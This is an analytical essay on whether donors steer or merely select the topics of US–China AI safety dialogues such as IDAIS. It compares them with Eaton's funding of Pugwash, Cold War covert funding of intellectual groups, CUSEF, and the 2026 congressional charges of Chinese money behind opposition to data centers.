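Several of the scientists at IDAIS had expressed concerns about advanced AI months or years before the Safe AI Forum existed. In 2014, Stuart Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking co-wrote a newspaper article that warned about superintelligent machines. Yoshua Bengio signed public warnings about advanced AI in the spring of 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting and before Tallinn's grant to his institute. Both Russell and Bengio helped convene that meeting, so they could have proposed a different subject.

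A critic could answer that the same donors funded both the field and the meetings. Open Philanthropy was the main early funder of Russell's center at Berkeley, which opened in 2016. Grants like this produced researchers, papers and a vocabulary, which made loss of control an obvious subject for a meeting of computer scientists in 2023. Philanthropy may have affected which research flourished, but Russell had published his concerns before his center received the money, so the grant can't have caused them.

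Participants can also refuse to sign. A joint statement is of little use to a donor if no famous scientist will sign it, which makes it difficult for donors to dictate what it says. Refusal is less useful against agenda control, because a participant can remove a paragraph on red lines but can't add conclusions from a discussion that never happened. Refusing may also be awkward, as the experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest suggest.

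Chinese participants have another reason to reject some proposals, because they need to stay on good terms with their government. Founders Pledge considers their bluntness an advantage. It describes "trial balloons", in which officials ask unofficial participants to raise an idea to see how the other side reacts before a diplomat risks proposing it. Chinese hosts have even more power than guests, because they provide the rooms and invitations for meetings in China, which in practice also depend on the Party's tolerance. A foreign donor can't fund a discussion there that the authorities won't allow.

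Loss of control may get much of its attention because American donors are willing to fund dialogues about it and Chinese experts are willing to attend. An American foundation might pay for a dialogue on the use of AI to monitor Chinese dissidents, but the organizer would struggle to find Chinese guests. Chinese experts would happily discuss American restrictions on chip exports, but many American donors would be uncomfortable sponsoring that dialogue. An AI system that escapes human control would threaten both countries, and neither government has to admit wrongdoing to discuss it.

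Security concerns further narrow the choice of topics. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that experts from rival countries could discuss without leaking knowledge that helps a rival build dangerous systems or revealing how advanced their own country's systems are.

Their concern is a reason to avoid detailed technical discussion of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, because the method makes a model more useful to whoever has it as well as easier to control. Guest and Williams recommend subjects such as red lines, lessons from national regulation, testing before release, and ways to detect abnormal behavior in a system. A donor with no particular views on AI who followed their advice would end up funding meetings much like IDAIS.

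Still, Guest and Williams were looking for subjects for talks about catastrophic risks, so their list would not have included wages or discrimination. They point out that commentators in China had also suggested subjects for such talks, and that academics and top government officials in both countries had raised concerns about these risks.

The National Committee's dialogue is also evidence against the idea that IDAIS's donors invented its agenda. In 2025, the committee's delegates called for talks on loss of control of AI, although they had met mainly to discuss the digital economy. None of the known IDAIS donors appears to have paid for that meeting. However, the two dialogues draw on the same small pool of experts, so the delegates' concern may not have been entirely independent.

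The other comparison follows IDAIS through a change of donors. Packard's grants began after Tallinn's known grants stopped, and its latest grant is listed under democracy and rights. If Packard had steered IDAIS closely, the next meeting might have turned to elections or civil liberties. Instead, participants at the April 2026 meeting in London warned of AI-driven attacks that could cause large-scale harm to society. This is weak evidence against the claim, because it is only one meeting and Open Philanthropy's successor may have remained the largest donor.

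### Steering and selection

Critics tend to describe funders as steering dialogues, meaning that the money leads people to discuss subjects they would otherwise have left out. Most of the available evidence fits selection at least as well, in which funders pay people who already wanted to discuss those subjects.

Suppose ten organizers each plan a US–China dialogue on AI. Four want to discuss loss of control, three military uses, and three jobs. A donor funds the first four, and the others find no money. Every dialogue that takes place is about loss of control, even though six of the ten organizers wanted to discuss something else and no one changed topic. If the donor had instead persuaded those six to switch, there would be ten dialogues on loss of control, including six whose organizers had first chosen another topic.

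Someone who attended only one of these meetings couldn't tell which had happened, but the difference matters for the last step of the critics' argument. If the donor only selected, the participants' statement may be sincere, and it would be wrong to call it the donor's opinion. But the number of dialogues about loss of control wouldn't show that experts in both countries care about it most, because selection can make the set of dialogues one-sided even if every meeting is honest.

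Better records would make it possible to tell the two apart:

| Record | Sign of steering | Sign of selection |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal and final grant agreement | Subjects change after talks with the donor | Subjects stay the same |
| Letters between donor and organizer | Donor suggests sessions or guests | Donor asks about costs and results |
| Draft agendas | Sessions disappear before a renewal decision | Sessions change when participants ask |
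| Rejected applications | Rejected organizers reapply with a new subject | Rejected organizers keep their subject or give up |
| Survey of participants before the meeting | Their priorities differ from the agenda | Their priorities match the agenda |
| Agendas after a change of donor | Subjects follow the new donor's interests | Subjects stay the same |

No single record would settle the question. An organizer might change a proposal because the donor had a good idea, and participants who know the agenda may report priorities that match it. Donors could reveal selection directly by publishing the subjects of the applications they reject. Steering would be harder to detect, because an organizer may anticipate a donor's wishes in the first proposal.

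### The dispute over catastrophic-risk donors

The best-known complaint about money and AI risk concerns Washington. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a fellowship program, run by the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, that placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics argued that the money was drawing lawmakers' attention toward future catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that strict licensing of advanced AI would benefit the leading developers, which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

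Defenders of this kind of giving answer that governments can deal with both sorts of harm, and that somebody has to prepare for disasters that busy officials ignore. The dispute is partly about how likely those disasters are, since people who consider loss of control a serious danger will see the grants as filling a gap, while others will see them as distorting the debate.

The complaint applies only loosely to dialogues, because the fellows worked in the offices that write laws and rules, while dialogue participants have to persuade such offices from outside. The donors also did not gain lasting control of policy in Washington. According to China Focus, Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, and by June his administration had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

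Catastrophic-risk donors may have more influence over the dialogues themselves, because the dialogues have fewer other funders. China Focus claims that such cooperation depends mainly on foundations committed to AI safety, and names Open Philanthropy, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. This is probably an exaggeration, since Berggruen and Minderoo support many other causes.

Donors with other concerns could also pay for dialogues. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest, with workers' rights and democracy among their priorities. At Founders Pledge's highest price per session, that would pay for more than 600 sessions. The foundations presumably had good reasons to spend most of the money in the United States. But if there is no US–China dialogue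 on AI and jobs, their choices explain its absence at least as well as Open Philanthropy's do.

### Cyrus Eaton and the first Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences are a better test of the claim than any AI dialogue, because historians can read the organizers' letters and minutes. The conferences' first patron, Cyrus Eaton, was a Canadian-born industrialist from Cleveland with interests in steel, coal and railroads. He had strong political opinions and voiced them openly.

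In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) reports that Eaton wrote to Russell within days and offered to pay for the conference if it was held at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer for a conference in Monte Carlo.

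Russell's group wanted money without conditions, so it planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957 instead, but the Suez Crisis disrupted travel and the plan collapsed. The group then reconsidered Eaton's offer, and 22 scientists from ten countries met at his lodge that July. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013) also describes a meeting that Eaton funded and Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat led. The two men had insisted that Eaton keep the conference separate from the retreats he held at the lodge for other guests.

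Eaton therefore got the location he wanted only after the scientists had run out of alternatives. His share of the costs varied over the next three years:

| Conference | Eaton's contribution | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, July 1957 | Paid for the conference | – |
| Lac Beauport, Quebec, March 1958 | Paid for the conference | – |
| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | $10,000 toward American travel; office staff | Austrian public money; about $14,000 from other donors |
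| Baden, Austria, summer 1959 | At most, help with the conference papers | Other sources |
| Pugwash, August 1959 | Paid for the conference | – |
| Moscow, November–December 1960 | None; attended as a guest | Soviet scientists hosted |

The scientists depended on Eaton's staff as well as his money. His assistant, Betty Royon, ran much of the administration, and her team worked through the night to type up the day's discussions. At Lac Beauport the team processed nearly 1,000 pages. When the scientists did without this help in Baden, Rotblat found the conference less effective than the earlier ones, "probably because of the lack of proper organization", and within weeks they were back at Eaton's lodge.

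By then Eaton had become an embarrassment to the Americans. On national television in May 1958, he said that surveillance in the United States was more extensive than the Gestapo's had been. He also called for the dismissal of the secretary of state. That year he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the Lac Beauport conference. He got a friendly reply and told the press about it, although the scientists had decided not to publish any documents from the meeting. In May 1960 Khrushchev walked away from a summit with Western leaders in Paris, then delayed his departure to chat with Eaton in front of the cameras. Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize the same year.

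Newspapers often treated the scientists' meetings as Eaton's, and he encouraged them to. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist and the leading American organizer, worried that the public would see the scientists as Eaton's puppets. The connection also discouraged other donors. The Ford Foundation refused to support the conferences, partly because it considered them too political and partly because it thought Eaton was already paying enough.

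The organizing committee spent much of a three-day meeting in June 1960 discussing what to do about Eaton. The British and American members wanted to distance themselves from him but feared his influence with the press, and the British physicist Cecil Powell advised against formally breaking with him. The Soviet members thought the others were overreacting. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist, pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and suggested that a competent press officer could correct any misunderstandings.

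The break came in September 1960, during the American presidential campaign, after a news agency reported that Eaton's "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow. Rabinowitch and two American colleagues wrote to the newspapers to explain that scientists had started the conferences and ran them, and that Eaton could attend future ones only as a guest. The Federation of American Scientists printed the full letter in a 1960 issue of its newsletter, *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly*.

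### What Eaton controlled

In the same letter, Rabinowitch and his colleagues stated that Eaton had never tried to influence the composition, program or conclusions of the conferences. This is useful testimony, but they wanted Washington to take the conferences seriously, and admitting that a friend of Khrushchev had interfered would have ruined them.

Their statement was too generous to Eaton. He had urged the scientists to include philosophers, historians and other thinkers, and to cooperate with humanist organizations. In September 1959 he sent a telegram asking them to endorse Khrushchev's new proposal for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch refused, saying the conferences would lose their value if they took sides. So Eaton did try to steer the conferences, but the scientists turned him down on the most important questions while he was still one of their main funders.

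They could do so partly because Russell's manifesto had called for the conference before Eaton offered to pay for it, which makes his first gift a clear case of selection. A committee of scientists also decided whom to invite and what to discuss. Eaton's power was mainly over the location, the paperwork and the publicity. His office prepared an introduction to the proceedings of the fourth conference that described him as the founder of the Pugwash movement, and Russell's wife, Edith, was furious when she read it.

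Royon's office also sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists around the world, which provides rare evidence of what people wanted from a dialogue. Most Western respondents preferred small meetings on specific problems, while most Soviet respondents preferred large public meetings that could influence opinion. Response rates were 20 percent in the West and 83 percent in the Soviet Union, so the Western answers may come mainly from enthusiasts. After 1960 the committee put off large public conferences and held private meetings, as most Western respondents had wanted, though Eaton would presumably have preferred more publicity.

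The wish to be heard in Washington seems to have affected the conferences more than Eaton's money did. In 1959 Rabinowitch wrote to Rotblat that governments would use the conferences as a channel only if the "establishments" trusted them. He wanted to invite military strategists and government advisers, and thought the private meetings could do without outspoken campaigners such as the chemist Linus Pauling. In September 1960 Jerome Wiesner, soon to be John F. Kennedy's science adviser, also argued that Pauling should stay away from Moscow to avoid bad publicity. Washington had this influence without paying for it. According to Sachse, once the British Foreign Office saw the benefits of the conferences, it tried to influence who was in the British delegation and what its members would say.

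The third step of the critics' argument, in which organizers anticipate what others want, therefore fits Pugwash quite well. But the organizers were mostly anticipating the reactions of officials and of foundations that had not yet funded them. Modern organizers who hope to brief the White House or the State Council have the same incentive to anticipate officials' reactions, whoever funds their meetings.

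Eaton's example applies only partly to today's donors. He was one man with a press office who enjoyed controversy, whereas Open Philanthropy and Packard employ professional staff who rarely comment on a dialogue in public. Quiet donors cause less embarrassment, but participants may also find it harder to notice what these donors want and refuse it.

### The Senate's investigation

The break with Eaton did not satisfy anti-communists in Congress. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences* (1961), a 143-page staff analysis, portrayed the meetings as a vehicle for Soviet influence. FAS printed some of its conclusions. The staff credited Eaton, the funder, with making the conferences possible, but blamed their general tone on Russell and the Soviet delegation rather than on Eaton. The staff believed this tone was meant to weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet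 aggression.

They also complained of a "veil of secrecy", because the organizers had sent the full proceedings to Khrushchev but had never published them in the United States. Sachse notes that Eaton's office mailed the proceedings to heads of state or government in general, and to earlier participants, so sending them to Khrushchev was less sinister than it sounds. Still, the complaint had some force, because readers who couldn't see the discussions had little to judge them by except who had attended and who had paid.

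Senator Thomas Dodd, a leading member of the subcommittee, repeated the accusations on television in Eaton's home city that June. BRACERS, the catalog of Russell's papers, includes a letter in which Eaton complained to Russell that Dodd had called the Soviet scientists political tools and the Americans who met them dupes.

The Kennedy administration took a different view. Its scientific advisers attended the conferences, and their contacts with Soviet scientists contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The scientists could hardly have attracted such people while newspapers were calling the meetings Eaton's. But the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), a second staff analysis, again dealt with Soviet attempts to influence the meetings, although Eaton had by then been out of the organization for four years. Two decades later, according to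 Founders Pledge, an official in the Reagan administration called Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse".

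## The claim that a dialogue's money hides a government

Cyrus Eaton paid for the early Pugwash conferences with his own money and enjoyed being known for it. A more damaging accusation against a dialogue is that its named funder is a front for a government. Intelligence services have secretly funded respectable organizations this way, so the suspicion isn't absurd. But critics often use "government money" to describe very different arrangements.

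When a government funds a dialogue openly, as Singapore's IMDA does when it organizes a conference, guests know who is paying before they accept the invitation, and readers can take that into account.

A state-linked foundation is a separate legal body that makes grants under its real name, but its leaders hold public office or depend on a government's goodwill. Even if all its grants are public, outsiders can't easily see whether it makes its own decisions.

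Covert state money reaches the recipient through an intermediary, so the donor listed in the recipient's books is not the real source. The recipients may be deceived too, and they can't refuse state money if they don't know that's what it is.

The evidence needed depends on the kind of government funding alleged. An announcement is enough to identify an open grant. To show that a foundation is linked to a state, a critic has to examine its leaders' careers and find some sign that officials influence its decisions. Proving covert funding requires tracing the money past the named donor, which usually takes a leak, a criminal case or a newly opened archive.

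### The CIA's foundations

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the best-documented system of covert funding. From the early 1950s it paid for the international work of the National Student Association, which represented American student governments. It also paid for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, founded in West Berlin in 1950. The organization held conferences for writers and scholars and supported magazines such as *Encounter* in London. Both groups competed with Soviet-backed rivals. Thomas Braden, who had run the program, later argued that the US Congress would never have voted money for such left-leaning groups.

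The money typically moved in three steps. The CIA gave it to a small foundation that existed mainly on paper, the foundation made a grant to an established charity with real donors, and the charity supported the students or writers. Anyone who checked the recipients' accounts would have found an ordinary gift from a reputable source. The practice was common. In the 1970s, Frank Church's Senate committee on the intelligence agencies examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations, not including Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, had made between 1963 and 1966. At least 108 of the grants involved CIA money, including nearly half of those for international activities.

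The CIA told only a few student leaders about its funding, after they had signed a secrecy agreement. Some of them passed on reports about foreign students they met. Those students thought they were talking to other students, and this should worry people who attend dialogues more than the rest of the story.

The system was exposed in stages. In 1964 Wright Patman, a Texas congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, revealed that the J. M. Kaplan Fund in New York had passed on CIA money, and named several small foundations that had supplied it. Journalists could then search public tax records for other charities those foundations had funded. The decisive leak came from Michael Wood, a fundraiser for the student association, whose president had confided in him. Wood went to *Ramparts*, a Californian magazine, and in February 1967 the association's leaders admitted the relationship as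 the magazine was about to publish.

The disclosure did the recipients considerable harm. The International Student Conference, through which the Americans had worked with foreign student unions, collapsed within about two years. Stephen Spender and Frank Kermode resigned as editors of *Encounter*, saying they had been misled. The Ford Foundation took over funding the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which changed its name but never recovered its standing. President Lyndon Johnson accepted a committee's recommendation that federal agencies stop secretly supporting American educational and voluntary organizations.

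It is less clear how much the money changed what people said. Most contributors to *Encounter* wrote what they believed, and the CIA had chosen the magazine's backers because they were already anti-communist. There are a few signs of steering. In 1958 the magazine turned down a harsh essay about American life by Dwight Macdonald, who blamed pressure from the Congress's Paris office. But exposure of the CIA funding damaged the credibility even of writers who had never changed their work to suit the funder, because readers could no longer tell who had.

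### Soviet and East German money

The Soviet Union supported Western peace groups, sometimes secretly and sometimes with little concealment. It barely concealed its support for the World Peace Council, which campaigned against Western nuclear weapons from around 1950. Western governments treated the council as a Soviet front for decades, and in 1989 the council acknowledged that about 90 percent of its income came from the Soviet Union.

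East Germany's support for groups in West Germany was better hidden. The German Peace Union, a small left-wing party, helped launch the Krefeld Appeal of 1980, which collected several million signatures against new American missiles in Europe. In November 1989, weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, the party's leaders clearly confirmed the accusation that East Germany funded it when they announced that events there had unexpectedly cut off a decisive source of money. The party had to lay off its staff and soon dissolved.

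Generals for Peace is a closer parallel to a modern dialogue. The group, formed in 1981, consisted of retired NATO officers who argued publicly against the missiles. Markus Wolf, the former head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that his service had helped set up the group and gave it about 100,000 marks a year. The link between them was Gerhard Kade, a West German academic who worked with the officers. The officers had real careers and, as far as anyone knows, sincere convictions. Wolf published his account after Germany had reunified and investigators had begun to open the files of the East German secret police.

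These cases came to light mostly because a state collapsed, so the recipients had years of influence before their funding was exposed. The exposure also harmed people who had received nothing. Most signatories of the Krefeld Appeal did not know who paid the Peace Union's staff and had their own reasons to dislike missiles near their homes.

Officials also accused people wrongly, or at least too broadly. In November 1982 President Ronald Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze. An FBI report published by the House Intelligence Committee in March 1983 found that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the campaign but neither dominated nor controlled it. With AI too, a rival government may be trying to influence a cause that would have been popular without it.

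### The China-United States Exchange Foundation

Tung Chee-hwa founded the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) in Hong Kong in 2008. A shipping heir, he had been Hong Kong's first chief executive after its return to China and was a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body through which the Communist Party works with people outside the party. CUSEF paid for Americans to visit China and for research and dialogues at American institutions. It described itself as independent and privately funded.

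CUSEF helped pay for the Sanya Initiative, a series of meetings between retired senior American and Chinese officers that began in 2008. Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, led the American side. The Chinese organizer was the China Association for International Friendly Contact. Mark Stokes and Russell Hsiao of the Project 2049 Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2013 that this association was a platform for the Chinese military department responsible for political warfare.

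The funding of the Sanya meetings was therefore fairly visible, but the host's military connections were less so. Critics also noticed that in November 2009 Owens called in the *Financial Times* for the United States to rethink the law under which it sells arms to Taiwan, as China had long demanded. The article doesn't prove that the meetings shaped his view, since he had business interests in Asia and may have held the same view anyway. But readers judging his argument would have wanted to know about all of these connections.

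CUSEF became notorious in November 2017, when *Foreign Policy* magazine described its work with well-known Washington institutions. Most of the evidence was already public. Tung held his office openly, and American publicists working for CUSEF had registered with the US government as agents of a foreign principal.

The University of Texas at Austin was then considering money from CUSEF for a new China center at its school of public affairs. Some faculty members objected, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the university in early January 2018 to warn of Chinese influence. Within two weeks the university's president, Gregory Fenves, replied that the center would not accept the money, citing possible conflicts of interest and limits on academic freedom.

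The university lost the grant but avoided having to explain it later. CUSEF never had the chance to interfere with the center, so nobody can say whether it would have. The center's founding director, David Firestein, went on to lead the George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations, which did agree to accept $5 million from CUSEF, as Axios reported in 2021.

### Washington's charges in 2026

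In 2026, members of Congress accused China of secretly paying for opposition to American AI. Nearly all of these accusations concern local campaigns against data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need.

The campaign in Congress built on an older investigation into Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and gives large sums to left-wing groups in the United States. In an early step on 8 April, Jason Smith, chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to examine American charities with ties to the Chinese Communist Party (House Ways and Means Committee, *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations*, 2026).

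In May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) brought data centers into the debate. Its author, Sam Lyman, described three channels of foreign influence: Chinese and Russian state media, groups that Singham funds, and European billionaires' foundations. Lawmakers took up the report quickly. On 4 June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed "strong evidence" of foreign campaigns linked to China, according to Portuondo's *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (2026).

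Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to the Justice Department six days later to ask for a full investigation of foreign efforts to slow the building of AI infrastructure. He cited Lyman's report in a footnote and complained that nobody in Singham's network had faced charges as an unregistered foreign agent. The department did not immediately comment, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign* (2026).

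Lyman repeated the accusation on 15 September before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. He estimated that the network had affected 21 campaigns in 14 states and about $23.6 billion of proposed investment, according to the Indian news agency IANS. A week later Smith and Moolenaar again wrote to the Treasury and the IRS. They asked whether charities had willingly served foreign interests and whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of foreign money, according to *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState.

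The committee had meanwhile subpoenaed three of the groups: The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental. Zhang (2026) reported in *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas* that they had until 20 October to hand over documents, or the committee might question 21 of their officials and staff under oath. The article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. BreakThrough News denied taking editorial direction from outside and accused the committee of targeting journalists for their views.

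### How strong the charges are

Lawmakers have some good evidence about how Singham's money traveled, and the route resembles the CIA's chain of foundations. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) cites reporting that more than $20 million from him and his wife reached one group between 2017 and 2022 through shell companies and donor-advised funds. Darin LaHood, a Republican on the committee, told The Epoch Times that "the original donor's name has been stripped away three or four times" before the money arrives.

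A donor-advised fund is not suspicious in itself. Jaan Tallinn's gifts to AI safety groups sometimes pass through one, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund still publishes his name. The People's Forum also named Singham as a donor in 2021, so at least part of his giving is public.

The weakest part of the case is the link between Singham and the Chinese government. He is an American who sold a software company and could have given away his own fortune. The best-known evidence that Beijing is the real payer concerns NewsClick, an Indian news site that he also supported, and each retelling has described it in stronger terms. Lyman first describes it accurately, as a charge sheet, or accusation by investigators, in which the Delhi police call the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". By the end of his report, Lyman calls the same claim "judicially identified", as if a court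 had decided it. Cotton then told the Justice Department that "various investigations have found" it.

Cotton's largest figure has a similar problem. He wrote that foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups. Lyman's report traces that money to foundations such as those of Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and Alan Parker, who is British. The total covers all their American giving, much of it for climate and other causes, and none of it is known to be Chinese. Lyman cites $39 million from foreign donors to twelve groups that actively oppose data centers. That is about 2 percent of Cotton's figure, and even this money may have paid for other work.

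The evidence of Chinese activity online is firmer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. RedState reports that one group produced posts blaming data centers for higher electricity bills, and that OpenAI thought the operators worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. In August the social network X found about 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China, about 200 of which were posting against data centers.

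These operations seem to have persuaded very few people. *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement by the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, reports that OpenAI found the posts had received "no authentic engagement". Lyman himself told the subcommittee that "Americans have genuine concerns" about data centers, and Cotton conceded the same. This looks a lot like the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union tried to influence a movement that did not need its help.

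Smith goes further than the published evidence. "We've tracked down Chinese money," he said of the groups that organize the protests, as quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. He may have seen documents that others have not. The letters and reports his committee has released show Singham's money and sympathies more clearly than a payment from Beijing. The ICNL, a nonprofit that tracks laws affecting charities, uses the word "allegedly" when it summarizes the September letter.

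Lyman's institute also has its own interests. The Bitcoin Policy Institute has argued for two years that the United States needs to lead in computing infrastructure, including for AI. Lyman used to be public policy director of Riot Platforms, which builds such infrastructure. He was also a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who later received the letters that relied on his work. The institute discloses both jobs on the same page as the report. These ties don't make his evidence wrong, and he is right that much of it comes from public records. But he asks readers to judge campaigners by their funders, so it would be odd to exempt him.

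Democrats have accused the administration of abuses of its own. In a letter of 1 September, published by Rep. Doggett's office (2026), they said the IRS had ignored sixteen questions, sent in April, about what they called the agency's "weaponization" against tax-exempt groups and their donors. Such a fight can do an organization great harm before anyone proves anything, since even temporary doubt about a dialogue organizer's tax status could scare off its donors.

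### Charges against the dialogues themselves

No one appears to have accused an established AI dialogue of hiding state money in the 2026 letters and hearings. Cotton does not name any of the dialogues or their funders in his letter. The nearest case is a public event he mentions.

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a 75-minute panel at the Capitol on the existential risks of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) lists Max Tegmark and David Krueger, who work at universities in the United States and Canada, among the speakers. It also lists Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who joined online. Because it was livestreamed and a senator chaired it, the panel was closer to a public hearing than to a Track II dialogue, but its subject and some of its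 guests would have suited an IDAIS meeting.

Critics attacked the panel before it began. Bessent objected that Sanders was asking foreign nationals how to regulate AI, in a post quoted by Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan and China. Fox News described Tsinghua as "CCP-funded". *The Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

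These critics objected to the speakers' government connections, which are public. Xue advises China's cabinet and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and Tsinghua is a state university. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026), where Xue is dean, published its own account of the event a week later. None of the critics seems to have claimed that somebody secretly paid for the panel, which would have been a strange claim because two speakers on a video call cost almost nothing.

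Lyman treated these open connections as evidence of a campaign. He pointed out that Zeng and Xue had often written for Chinese state media or given interviews to them, and that Xue, like Singham's groups, had criticized American restrictions on chip exports. He concluded that the two men had been "executing" a state media playbook. A simpler explanation is that Chinese experts publish in Chinese newspapers and usually dislike export controls on China. To show that the two men were following instructions, he would need evidence of the instructions. He left open whether his three channels coordinate with one another and said investigators should find out.

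The Beijing organization Concordia AI is a useful comparison. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed its staff on China's approach to AI. The delegation also met companies in New York and Washington and discussed whether the United States and China might slow the development of advanced AI together. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, describes the trip in detail and mentions no accusation about its funding, even though Congress was looking hard for Chinese influence on American AI that year. The lack of a reported accusation is weak evidence, since most lawmakers may not have noticed the trip.

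The accusations could still spread. In July Representative Lance Gooden asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign interference in American AI policy as a whole, including "obscure funding streams", according to his office. Lyman's category of foreign billionaires would also cover Tallinn, an Estonian who has funded both the Safe AI Forum and campaigns to halt advanced AI. Tallinn's grants are public and Estonia is an American ally, but the report included Wyss even though his grants are also public and Switzerland is not an enemy.

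Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, gave the September hearing a more careful account of how influence might work. Beijing "cannot simply command" an American university or think tank, he said, so it has to cultivate relationships with people there and can reward them with access to officials, data and research partners. Dialogues do run this risk. An organizer who needs Chinese officials to approve next year's guest list has a reason to avoid offending them, even if all the money came from California.

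### Suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials have long treated foreign money for civil society as a possible tool of the American government, and they can cite the CIA's record in support. Their favorite example is the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress created in 1983 and funds openly. One of its founders, Allen Weinstein, said in 1991 that much of its work was what the CIA had done covertly a generation earlier. China announced sanctions on the endowment in 2019, and in a 2022 fact sheet the foreign ministry called it the American government's "white gloves", a Chinese expression for a respectable front for someone else's dirty work.

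The endowment's money is an open state grant, and the foreign ministry objects to the money's purpose. Disclosure only answers the accusation of concealment. Reading the endowment's annual report won't reassure a Chinese official who thinks Washington wants to weaken the Communist Party.

Private donors to AI dialogues raise a different doubt, because some of them also pay for research that helps the United States compete with China. The clearest case is Open Philanthropy, which provided $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), launched by Georgetown University in January 2019. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence services' research agency. Its researchers studied how China obtains advanced technology and recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment. Several of them later joined the Biden administration, which restricted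 such exports in October 2022.

The $55 million grant is about 47 times the $1,167,513 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Safe AI Forum. A Chinese participant at IDAIS could reasonably wonder which grant better reflects the donor's intentions, or whether remarks made over dinner might end up in a security paper.

Both grants are public, and a single motive could explain both. Someone who fears that advanced AI could escape human control might want scientists to talk and also want fewer countries to be able to build it. No published record shows that CSET received information from an AI dialogue or that the Safe AI Forum asked for any.

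It is also hard to find a Chinese official or newspaper making this complaint about Open Philanthropy. Chinese state media direct their accusations about AI money mainly at American industry. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* attacks Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Drawing on Taylor Lorenz's reporting for *Wired*, the article says that the group offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to warn Americans about Chinese AI, and that some influencers did not disclose who had paid them.

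People's Daily Online belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper, so it has an obvious interest in the story. But its charge is very similar to the one Republicans make against Singham's groups, and in one respect it is easier to prove, because the payments Lorenz described bought specific messages.

Chinese commentators are also suspicious of AI companies that call for caution. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged leading American laboratories to slow down. *China Daily* called this a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The party newspaper *Global Times* quoted an unnamed expert who thought his motives were mainly commercial.

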